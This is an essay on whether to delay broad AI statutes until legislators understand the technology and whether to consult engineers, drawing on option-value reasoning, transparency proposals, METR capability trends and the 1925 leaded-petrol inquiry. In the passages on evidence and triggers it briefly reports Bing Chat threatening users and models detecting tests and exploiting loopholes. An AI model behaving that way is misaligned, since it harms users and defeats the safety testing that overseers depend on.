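# Whether to delay AI legislation until regulators understand the technology, and whether to consult engineers before drafting it

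## What the dispute is about and how engineers enter lawmaking

Lawmakers, legal scholars and people who build artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether legislatures should pass broad AI statutes before their members understand the technology. One side holds that legislators who don't understand AI will write poorly targeted laws, so they should wait, and should consult engineers before drafting anything. The other side answers that waiting has drawbacks too, and that governments need some laws in order to learn. "Engineers" here means people who build, test or study the technology, whoever pays them. A "broad statute" is a law that covers AI across many uses or industries, rather than one use, such as hiring software, or one kind of harm.

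In September 2026 more than two dozen members of Congress and governors told the news site Axios that they had never or rarely used AI. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) named several who hold senior posts, including Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Rob Flaherty, a Democratic strategist, called this a real problem because people who do not know what AI can do cannot work out what to do about it. Pallone replied through a spokesperson that nobody has to take heroin to know that governments should regulate it. Senator Tim Kaine saw no need to use AI to legislate on it because he had read a lot about it. Other members use it daily, and Representative Don Beyer went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning.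 Some of those who abstain run important committees, but two dozen people out of 535 members and 50 governors do not show how common abstention is.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues for holding back, starting from the economist Friedrich Hayek's "knowledge problem", the idea that the facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people and nobody can collect them. To write good rules for self-driving cars, legislators would have to know what cameras, radar and driving software can do. They would also have to know how people in each town drive, how much risk each person accepts and how the local weather affects the roads. Engineers could supply the technical facts, but nobody could supply the rest, since people often do not know their own preferences until they have to choose. A legislature that acts anyway has to write its guess into law, punishes whoever departs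 from it, and then finds the law hard to repeal. Courts can already apply the general law of fraud, negligence and consumer protection to AI.

Ron De Jesus, a privacy officer at the software company Transcend, supplied the other half of the claim in an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He wants technologists to help draft AI bills from the start, because drafters who ignore technical reality produce duties that companies cannot carry out and protections that do not work. Together, the two halves make a strong claim. An ill-targeted law, meaning one that burdens conduct it was not meant to reach or misses conduct it was, does lasting damage. Engineers can often spot such problems in advance, so legislators should delay a broad statute until they have consulted engineers and understand the technology.

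Delaying legislation and consulting engineers are separate proposals, and their advocates do not always want both. Dickinson wants legislatures to wait but distrusts consultation, because lawmakers who go to industry for technical information risk writing rules that favour it. De Jesus wants lawmakers to consult engineers but says this is not an argument against regulation. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff of California (2026) describes four years of learning from experts, companies and researchers, and concludes that Congress cannot wait. According to De Jesus, members of Congress proposed a pause on state AI regulation in 2025 with little input from technical experts.

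### Three meanings of "understanding"

A legislator who understands AI might know how the systems work internally, what they can do, or what harm they cause. Few laws require all three kinds of knowledge.

Drafters who prescribe a design need to know how the technology works. Bills in California and Florida would have required watermarks, marks that identify content as AI-made, on certain kinds of generated material. De Jesus pointed out that engineers had no completely reliable way to make watermarks last, and that some AI models could remove them. A legislator could fully understand how faked images deceive people and still write an unworkable watermark requirement.

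If "until they understand" means understanding how the technology works internally, though, the wait may never end. Rusbridger argues in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI* that the technology is developing so fast that even the people building it do not understand it.

Other laws depend on what a system can do. If a statute required outside testing of any model able to break into a power company's network, its drafters would need to know how a tester could detect that ability and roughly which models have it, but not where it comes from. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on AI governance by the scholar Maas, reports that Maas prefers this focus on capabilities. In Maas's view, bans on techniques work poorly because the same technique may serve both harmless and harmful ends. Personal use of AI probably helps most with learning what systems can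 do. Kaine told Axios that the only AI he knew much about was a tool that summarises email chains and often gets them wrong. Anyone who judged the field by that tool would greatly underestimate what AI can do.

For a third group of laws, drafters only need to understand the harm. In 2024, New Hampshire made it illegal to distribute a deepfake (a realistic AI-made imitation of a person) in order to harass, defame or extort. The drafters had to know what such a video does to its victim, but not how the network that generated it works. Pallone's comparison holds up well for laws like this one. Legislators can regulate heroin without trying it because they have good evidence of what it does.

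New technology often causes familiar kinds of harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of pollution from a new engine, which regulators can act on before they fully understand the engine because chemists already know what its exhaust will do. The same article finds that risks are harder to manage when a technology's capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. That description fits AI as a whole much better than it fits deepfakes, which is a reason to expect more trouble from a broad statute than from a narrow one.

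### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, set out the standard version of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a society can still steer it but knows too little about its effects to justify doing so. Later the effects are plain, but firms, customers and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his summary of the early stage: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Cars followed this pattern, as manufacturers put millions of polluting cars on the road before governments required them to cut emissions.

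Supporters of delaying AI legislation can point out that waiting gives legislators time to learn about the technology. Economists call the benefit of postponing a decision that is hard to undo the option value of waiting. Opponents can point out that the legislature loses some control over the technology while it waits.

Collingridge thought societies could do something about the dilemma. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite it constantly but seldom engage with the rest of the argument, much of which concerns remedies. Collingridge advised societies to keep several options open, prefer decisions they can easily correct, and keep looking for mistakes afterward. Collingridge used the term "control cost" for what it takes to remedy a decision that turns out wrong. The examples were technologies such as nuclear power, but a statute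 has a control cost too. Dickinson's worry about repeal is in effect a claim that this cost is very high for statutes. If so, how easily a legislature can amend an AI law matters about as much as when it passes one.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines the "pacing problem" as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. This is separate from the Collingridge dilemma, which would remain even if a legislature could pass a bill overnight, because its members would not yet know what to put in it. Legislators who fully understood today's systems would still face the pacing problem, because the technology would have changed by the time their law took effect.

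One problem with waiting until regulators understand AI is that their understanding can also go out of date. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, observed that the leading approaches to AI research had changed repeatedly over six decades, and that experts on current AI might struggle to judge the risks of what came next. Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, would rely on soft law, meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and similar commitments that courts don't enforce, but concedes that it is far from a perfect tool. Kreps (2024), in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies*, is less worried about law lagging behind technology because old statutes often stretch to new inventions. American courts, for example, are applying a 1976 copyright act to the training of AI models. Kreps considers nuclear weapons a rare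 case with no usable precedent, for which Congress had to write the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 from scratch.

### From idea to technical standard

A bill in the US Congress to require labels on AI-made video, for example, would begin as an idea, perhaps from a member, a constituent or a company. Engineers can take part at this stage by publishing a finding or writing to a member, and occasionally the legislator is an engineer. Steve Elkins, a Minnesota state representative with a long background in information technology, designed that state's consumer privacy act. According to De Jesus, it was the first such act to require companies to keep an inventory of the data they hold.

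Next, the member's aides decide what the bill should do, and lawyers draft the statutory text. They can consult engineers but don't have to, even though the definitions they write at this stage determine whom the law covers. Scherer found no widely accepted definition of AI even among experts (the leading textbook offered eight) and expected any legal definition to cover too much or too little. An engineer might warn the drafters that "video altered by AI" includes footage from any phone that sharpens its pictures automatically.

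The bill then goes to a committee, which may let it die or hold a hearing and invite witnesses. Hearings are the most visible way for engineers to take part. Scherer doubts their value for new technologies, because only the committee's own members hear the testimony and they cannot spend long on any one bill. Members also differ in how much they understand. Kreps recounts that at a House hearing on quantum computing, Representative Adam Kinzinger told a witness that he could understand about 50 percent of what the witness said. Only 7 percent of members of the 2017–2019 Congress reported a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Kreps still thinks hearings are useful, because both members and the public learn from them. Researchers have tried to measure how much testimony and written comments change the outcome.

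After the hearing, the committee amends the text, and members may amend it again on the floor. Engineers have no formal role in these amendments, even though changing three words can undo a careful definition in an afternoon. The outsiders most likely to notice such a change are lobbyists, because tracking amendments is part of their job. The two chambers then vote, and most members voting have not heard any of the witnesses.

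If the bill becomes law, it may set only a goal and leave the detail to an agency. Scherer thinks elected members should weigh the values at stake and agencies with specialist staff should work out the content. Under a procedure called notice and comment, a US agency normally publishes a draft rule, takes written comments from anyone, and must consider them before making the rule final. An engineer without contacts in Congress can use this procedure to explain, for example, why a proposed label would disappear whenever a user trims the video.

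In some fields, the last stage is a technical standard, which specifies in detail how to comply with a general legal duty. For the video bill, it might set the label's file format. Expert committees usually write such standards, so engineers do the drafting at this stage, and many of them work for firms that will have to comply.

Much engineering advice arrives after the vote, and a statute can be sound even if its drafters left most technical questions open. But a standards committee cannot narrow a statute that covers the wrong videos, and an agency usually cannot move a deadline that Congress has fixed. Engineers therefore need to see a bill's scope, definitions and dates before the vote, and preferably before anyone has a draft to defend.

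### Which engineers

Company engineers know the newest systems best, including those their employers have not released. Scherer notes that when a technology is young, the researchers developing it may be the only people able to assess its risks. But company engineers also answer to their employers. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, describes AI engineers as acting at the behest of companies that pursue profit over safety, and proposes licensing them so that they answer to a profession as well. A company engineer may sincerely recommend a rule that the company can meet cheaply and a smaller rival cannot. Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules to serve the interests of the firms they govern. It is called information capture when it works through the firms' control of technical information. This requires no bad faith, because officials who know only what the firms have explained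 to them will base the rules on that.

De Jesus addresses this objection, quoting a comparison of tech executives who educate lawmakers to a fox giving advice on henhouses. De Jesus replies that industry benefits even more from a system that is full of blind spots or shaped by lobbyists behind closed doors. This is a fair answer to anyone who would exclude engineers altogether. But a committee that hears only from company engineers will mostly hear from companies, and the reply does not help it choose which engineers to consult.

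Independent researchers, in universities, non-profit groups or on their own, know how to test a system from outside and what its failures look like. In 2007 Stefan Berteau was testing Facebook's privacy settings and uncovered Beacon, a feature that recorded what users did on other websites. Kreps writes that Berteau's published findings started the movement that led Facebook to shut Beacon down. But outsiders seldom see unreleased models or a company's internal test results. They also have their own stakes in grants and reputation, and sometimes a theory to defend. Collingridge was wary of experts in general. Genus and Stirling report the view that experts tend towards optimism and serve the organisations that commission them, and that a few authorities can dominate a field. Collingridge proposed expecting experts to disagree and accepting them as advocates, as long as others could scrutinise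 what they said.

Government technical staff know what an agency can enforce, and may be able to use its legal powers to see records that outsiders cannot. Lina Khan set up an Office of Technology at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, in 2023. De Jesus attributes the agency's action against two companies, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics, to the Khan team's understanding of how data brokers operate. Delaware, Texas and four other states have hired technical experts to support investigations. These staff benefit if their agency's remit grows, and some may hope to work later in the industry they oversee. Recruiting them is a harder problem, because private firms pay a premium for the few specialists in a young field. As Scherer points out, agencies are therefore least likely to recruit them when their knowledge would be most useful.

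## The reasoning for waiting and the costs of waiting

Advocates of waiting worry most that statutes are hard to repeal. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, call statutes "sticky" because firms adapt their business to a new law, and the people who earn a living from compliance then have a reason to defend it. According to The National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025), legislators also defend old laws to protect their own reputations. Neither article gives figures on how often legislatures repeal bad laws. Dickinson and Frazier's main example is a California rule on the flammability of furniture fabric. Manufacturers nationwide came to follow it, which spread flame retardants that may be toxic, and the harm to health became clear only later. The example shows that a mistake can last and spread, but not how often that happens.

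Definitions also go out of date. Several AI bills use a compute threshold, which triggers legal requirements when a developer trains a model with a set amount of computation. The amount is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Legislators in California and New York chose such thresholds to reach only the largest models, but Dickinson and Frazier expect many more models to cross them as developers use more computation. The laws would then cover models that legislators didn't intend to regulate.

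Dickinson's point that general law already covers many AI harms has some support in practice. Chisholm (2026), in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, cites a 2024 case in which a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada negligent because its chatbot had invented a refund policy. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. In the United States, civil rights statutes already cover hiring software. Chisholm doesn't oppose every new rule, but thinks a legislator who wants one should identify the danger, show why current law can't address it, and write a remedy for that gap.

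Courts mostly act after someone has suffered harm, though, and a plaintiff has to show who caused it. Judge-made law can also do the sort of damage these writers expect from statutes. The National Law Review cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that a surge in liability risk for polymer suppliers greatly reduced innovation in medical implants. The article offers this as a warning about regulation, but the risk came from tort law, which Dickinson and Frazier would rely on instead.

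Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should go beyond existing law only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Many people had called GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, too dangerous to release, but Casado saw little effect on security threats from the much more powerful models that followed. People had also feared that deepfakes would skew the 2024 US presidential election, but Casado knew of no meaningful example.

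That was in December 2024. The evidence has since grown, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that governments commissioned in 2023. They report more cases of attackers using AI in real cyberattacks. In 2025 several companies also added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This may or may not satisfy Casado, who never specifies how much evidence is enough. Casado also describes marginal risk as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy. An AI system that made ordinary fraud ten times cheaper might not qualify, because fraud is an old class of risk.

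Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, agreed that few regulators understood AI well enough to write good laws, but wanted governments to address this by compelling large AI companies to disclose their activities in detail, much as publicly traded companies must disclose their finances. In *What Lawmakers Need to Know About AI*, from the months before the European Union passed its AI Act, Ng listed questions that at best a few people in the world had the information to answer, such as how AI-driven political advertising was affecting elections. Ng feared that regulators would talk to some academics and executives and come away thinking they understood. If Ng was right that so few people have this information, a legislature will not get it simply by waiting.

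### A worked example

In The Dispatch's *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?*, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues for waiting. He treats the power to regulate as a real option, which in finance is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. He argues that this option is worth keeping while there is more to learn.

An example with invented numbers shows when this argument works. Suppose a legislature has drafted an AI law and thinks it equally likely to be well aimed or badly aimed. A well-aimed law benefits the public by 100 units, and a badly aimed one harms the public by 80 units. Passing the law now therefore has an average net benefit of 10 units, which is half of 100 minus half of 80.

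Suppose instead that the legislature waits a year, learns whether the law is well aimed, and passes it only if it is. Half the time it gains 100 and half the time it gains nothing, for an average of 50. Subtracting *h*, the harm from a year without the law, makes waiting worth 50 − *h*. Acting now is worth 10 on average, so waiting is better if *h* is below 40. This 40 is the option value of waiting, which comes from avoiding a 50% chance of losing 80.

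If the legislature can repeal a bad law after losing only 20, acting now is worth half of 100 minus half of 20, or 40. Waiting is then better only if *h* is below 10. Easy repeal removes most of the reason to wait, because the legislature can learn by trying the law.

The legislature might also learn nothing from a year of waiting. Suppose *q* is the probability that it learns what it needs, and that otherwise it faces the same gamble as before, worth 10. For the law that it cannot repeal, waiting is then worth 50*q* + 10(1 − *q*) − *h*, which is more than 10 only if *h* is below 40*q*. The limit on *h* would be 40 if learning were certain, but it is only 10 if the chance of learning is one in four.

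People on the two sides of this dispute would use different numbers. Dickinson and Frazier would keep the loss from a bad law at 80 or raise it, because they think laws are rarely repealed. Someone who expects legislatures to amend their mistakes would set it nearer 20. Chisholm would value a well-aimed law at less than 100, because existing law already does some of what the new law would do. If that value were 60 and the other numbers stayed the same, passing the law now would lose 10 on average.

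The odds depend on how well the drafters know their subject. For a narrow deepfake law like New Hampshire's, they are surely better than even. At four in five, acting now is worth 64 and waiting is worth 80 − *h*, so waiting is better only if *h* is below 16. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for broad statutes.

The hardest number to agree on is *h*. It includes ordinary harm, such as fraud, and the loss of control that Collingridge described. Casado evidently thinks that a year of delay does little harm, while others worry about disasters. If the law would prevent a one-in-a-hundred chance of a disaster with a harm of 5,000, that alone adds 50 to *h*, and waiting is the worse choice in every version above. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that such probabilities are not meaningful for AI because there are no past data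 to calibrate them. If they are right, nobody can estimate how much the worst risks add to *h*, but that doesn't mean *h* is small.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In September 2024, during a dispute over a California bill on advanced AI that the governor later vetoed, seventeen researchers proposed a middle position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence, and they feared that major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They did not define "highly committal", so readers have to guess which laws must meet that standard.

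They still recommended some action in the meantime. They wanted more research on risks ranging from scams to biological weapons, and thought transparency requirements for advanced models would help that research. They also favoured laboratory tests for dangerous abilities and a system for reporting harm after release, and thought a register of capable models might improve transparency. They complained that no solid evidence supported the compute thresholds American and European officials had chosen.

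*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is the main reply. It accepts that evidence is indispensable, but argues that the existing evidence on AI is biased, so a government that waits for evidence will neglect some risks. One bias arises because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company patched the problem but never published a report on its cause, although researchers could have learned a lot from one.

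Money is another source of bias. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for large technology companies or taken funding from them. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. For example, a model's insults to an ethnic group are easier to notice than its tendency to associate the group with worse jobs. A record without disasters can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it was destroyed on its tenth, and the earlier successes helped engineers discount warnings.

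They also point out that industries facing regulation over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change called for more evidence as a way to delay it. Casper and colleagues compare a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress, which urged no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", with a 2024 letter from members of Congress against the California bill. The two sound very similar. But the US Surgeon General had reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing evidence that already existed. Nobody has comparable evidence about an AI catastrophe. The comparison works better for harms already documented, such as faked intimate images.

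Casper and colleagues also found that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that their article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had founded AI companies. Casado has been more open about his conflict of interest. Fortune (2024) reported that he admitted to having a bias as a venture capitalist and said that venture capitalists should not drive the conversation about the California bill. Conflicts of interest are a good reason to check an argument carefully, but they do not refute it. The researchers with company ties had also put their names to a call for more transparency from companies like their own.

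In 2025 all seventeen and three others published a second statement that came closer to their critics' position. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited scientific uncertainty, and this time they listed several of their company ties. They urged governments to require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, especially to the public. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers who test AI systems in good faith, because many companies' terms of service forbid the methods this testing requires. The two groups still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before restricting what companies may do.

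Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, the lead authors on either side, both belonged to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report, by Bengio and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma", which arises because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective measures, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations. Its dilemma is less hopeful than Collingridge's, because if AI keeps changing faster than researchers can study it, the evidence may always concern the previous generation of systems.

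### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues want governments to start with evidence-seeking rules, whose main purpose is to produce information, such as a duty to report accidents. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how developers go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues concede that poor understanding of a technology can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner.

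A badly chosen definition does more harm in a law that restricts which models companies may release than in one that only requires companies to register them. If a legislature sets a compute threshold too low, the first law blocks harmless products, while the second makes some companies file unnecessary forms.

Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for AI rules. A government could set up an institute to study AI and require developers to register their most advanced models. Developers would have to assess risks, pay independent assessors to do the same, and report serious incidents promptly. They would also have to document how they secure their models and whether they have a procedure for shutting them down. Other rules would protect whistleblowers and let courts compare one developer's safety documents with another's. Casper and colleagues found that, as of February 2025, the European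 Union had fully achieved nine of these objectives. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States had each fully achieved only the first, setting up an institute.

Supporters of legislating now want a legal duty to document risks because companies otherwise have a reason not to write dangers down. If an engineer warns a manager by email about a design flaw, an injured customer's lawyer may later show that email to a jury. Company lawyers therefore advise staff to be careful about what they record. Under a legal duty to document risks, a company could also be penalized for failing to record them.

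One objection is that these measures would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. Another objection is that disclosure would lead to stricter laws later. They answer that disclosure could have this effect only by persuading policymakers, and that a democratic society should not need protection from information.

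The second reply is convincing, but the first understates the burden. One of the 15 objectives is to label AI-generated content, and Ron De Jesus complained that engineers had no completely reliable way to comply with state watermark bills. Documents can also be expensive. A Texas bill in early 2025 would have required companies to write several kinds of report and keep them current. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst quoted in The Dispatch, pointed out that developers modify advanced language models almost every month, so companies would have to update the reports constantly. Dickinson and Frazier compare such duties to the environmental impact statements that US law requires for some projects, which may cost $250,000 to $2 million each. They warn that a government without staff who can evaluate the reports will learn little from them.

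Companies may also report inaccurately. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) identifies a gap between what companies must legally disclose and what anyone can verify. Its main example is American nutrition labelling, which Casper and colleagues also use as their example for process rules. An evidence-seeking rule needs a budget for inspection, or at least a penalty that makes lying risky.

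In the worked example, a good evidence-seeking rule raises *q*, the chance of learning. If a reporting law raises it from one in four to three in four, the year of waiting becomes worth 20 more (40 times one half), so the law is worth passing if it costs less than 20. The option-value argument can therefore support passing a reporting law immediately while a broad statute waits, even though the argument seems to favour doing nothing.

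People who otherwise disagree about AI come closest to agreeing on transparency. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* lists Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who chairs the safety report, and Ball, who later became a White House adviser, among its supporters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of common ground among AI researchers, notes that policymakers could greatly help research by setting up ways for leading developers to report evidence. *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, by the developer Anthropic, argues that policymakers could learn from disclosure whether further regulation is needed, and that a legal duty to disclose would stop companies from withdrawing what they now publish voluntarily.

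Disclosure gets harder when the information is valuable to competitors. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, spent part of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to state its broadest conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but a legislator who reads the assessment still has to take much of it on trust. The 15 objectives include a partial remedy, which is to publish redacted documents and give the authorities complete ones.

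### Whether understanding catches up

The case for waiting depends on *q*, the chance that a legislature will learn what it needs to know before the answer changes. METR has the best-known measure of how fast AI systems change. It gives a model many tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. The model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it completes about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months as of November 2026.

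If that rate held for two years, it would produce almost seven doublings, or about a hundredfold increase. Even a one-year wait, as in the worked example, would allow a tenfold increase. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a longer doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, which would mean roughly an elevenfold increase in two years.

Specialists also have trouble keeping up. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after a new model had reached about 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Few legislative committees can revise their views that often.

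Difficulty for AI does not rise in proportion to task length, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equal in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizons are also uncertain. The 12-hour estimate that surprised Cotra had a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The rate of growth looks more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long people take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. A systematic error in those human times could still change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

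The measure also works best for tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR tried some tasks that call for judgment, including designing new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Work inside companies is also messier than a benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own use of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. The trend is therefore not good evidence that the systems of 2028 will do a hundred times as much useful work.

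A time horizon also doesn't measure how much a legislature needs to know. Faked intimate images hurt their victims in much the same way whichever model produced them, so a law against them can last through many doublings. A year of fraud reports stays useful even if the fraudsters switch to a newer model. But a law that names particular abilities or sets a compute threshold can go out of date within a year at the current pace. For drafters of such a law, *q* may be close to zero unless they leave the details to someone who can revise them.

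Even after a year of study, a regulator might know less, in some respects, about the next model than about the last one. Bengio and colleagues report that safety testing before release has become harder, because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests.

### Laws that expire, start late or wait for a trigger

A legislature can also limit the damage from its own ignorance by adding a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Dickinson and Frazier like this device because supporters of the law then have to show that it works. In the example, a sunset clause cuts the loss from a bad law from 80 towards 20. But good laws can lapse as well, through deadlock or lobbying. Suppose that a good law lapses one time in five and then delivers only half its value, so its average worth falls from 100 to 90. If the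 loss from a bad law falls to 20, acting now is worth 35, still much better than the 10 it is worth without the clause. Waiting is then better only if *h* is below 15.

A sunrise clause delays a law's start until certain conditions exist. For example, Dickinson and Frazier would delay a requirement to submit safety reports until an agency has staff who can evaluate them. This would keep reports from going unread, but opponents could block the law by refusing to fund the agency. A fixed start date avoids that problem but may arrive before anyone is ready. Dickinson and Frazier also recommend a compulsory review of whether the law reduced the harm it targeted, with the reviewers and measures chosen in advance. They doubt that legislatures will do much of this, because voters reward visible action and punish anything that looks like backtracking.

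Regulatory sandboxes let selected firms try a product on real customers under supervision, with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened a well-known one in 2016. A regulator can learn a lot about one product, such as a lending system, from a sandbox at little risk to the public. Sandboxes are less informative about general-purpose models, which have millions of uses, and they will rarely reveal misuse, because criminals are unlikely to take part in a supervised trial.

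Trigger-based rules tie a legal response to a future event. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint that would match possible conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses. People who disagree about whether AI will ever help someone carry out a large cyberattack could still agree on what to do if it does. The main reason to settle this in advance, given in Transformer, is that nobody wants to wait for a catastrophe as evidence. Casper and colleagues agree with the aim but find the accompanying milestones too vague to tell when anyone has met them.

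Choosing the trigger is difficult. A compute threshold is easy to measure but may track danger poorly. A capability trigger tracks danger better, but it depends on tests, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that statutes cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Regulators can identify a large company without testing its models, so this trigger should last longer than a technical one. However, it would not cover a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

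## Leaded petrol and embryo research, where governments asked experts first

Governments faced a similar choice over two earlier technologies. In 1925 the US government asked experts whether leaded petrol was safe before deciding whether to restrict it. Americans went on absorbing lead from car exhaust for half a century after the experts met. In 1982 the British government asked a committee what the law should say about research on human embryos, and Britain then passed a law that still governs this research. Both cases concern a single product or practice, so they are more like a narrow AI law than a broad one.

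### Leaded petrol in the United States

In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped petrol engines from "knocking", which wastes power and can damage the engine. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and the next year General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey founded the Ethyl Corporation to market the additive. Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. In *A 'Gift of God'?*, Rosner and Markowitz trace scientists' warnings about adding it to petrol back to 1922.

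In October 1924 tetraethyl lead poisoned dozens of workers at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey. Of those affected, 80% had convulsions and five people died, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. New York City and several other places soon banned leaded petrol. The following April Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that poisoning from exhaust would develop so gradually that the fuel would be almost universal before the government noticed. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his speech, in which he asked whether "scientific experts are to be consulted" or whether profit would come before everything else.

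Hugh Cumming, the Surgeon General and head of the US Public Health Service, did consult them. He called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925, and Ethyl suspended sales. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records that the Secretary of the Interior gave one of the opening addresses. Charles Kettering, president of Ethyl and head of research at General Motors, put the industry's case. So did Robert Kehoe, a young doctor the companies had hired to investigate the poisonings, and Frank Howard of Ethyl, who called the additive a "gift of God". Henderson and Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on industrial poisons, spoke against them.

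Everyone agreed that the factory deaths had to stop, and Ethyl promised to make production safer. The remaining dispute was over the exhaust, because nobody knew what breathing small amounts of lead for years would do to people. The company speakers thought the government had no reason to ban a valuable fuel without evidence that it harmed the public, while their critics thought the companies should have to show it was safe. Executives also said that nothing else would reduce engine knocking, although alcohol does. *Ethyl lead gas history* describes this as a false claim made to protect profits.

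Cumming then appointed a committee of six academics and a state health official, none of them company staff. The Surgeon General's committee (1926) had instructions to report "if possible by January first next", which gave it about seven months. Government doctors examined 252 men in Ohio, comparing 134 drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol with 57 who used ordinary petrol and 61 men from factories where lead exposure was known to be serious. They found no lead poisoning they could attribute to the fuel, although some of the men who handled it had stored a little lead in their bodies. The committee concluded in the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) that there were no good grounds for banning the fuel as long as regulations controlled its distribution and use.

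The study could not have detected the harm that mattered most. Leaded petrol had been on sale for less than three years, so the study could not show the effects of ten or twenty years of exposure. All the subjects were working men, but lead does most of its damage to the brains of young children. The committee recognised the first problem and warned that longer experience might show that even small amounts of lead stored in the body caused chronic disease, and that conditions might change as the fuel spread. It therefore wanted the government to continue the research.

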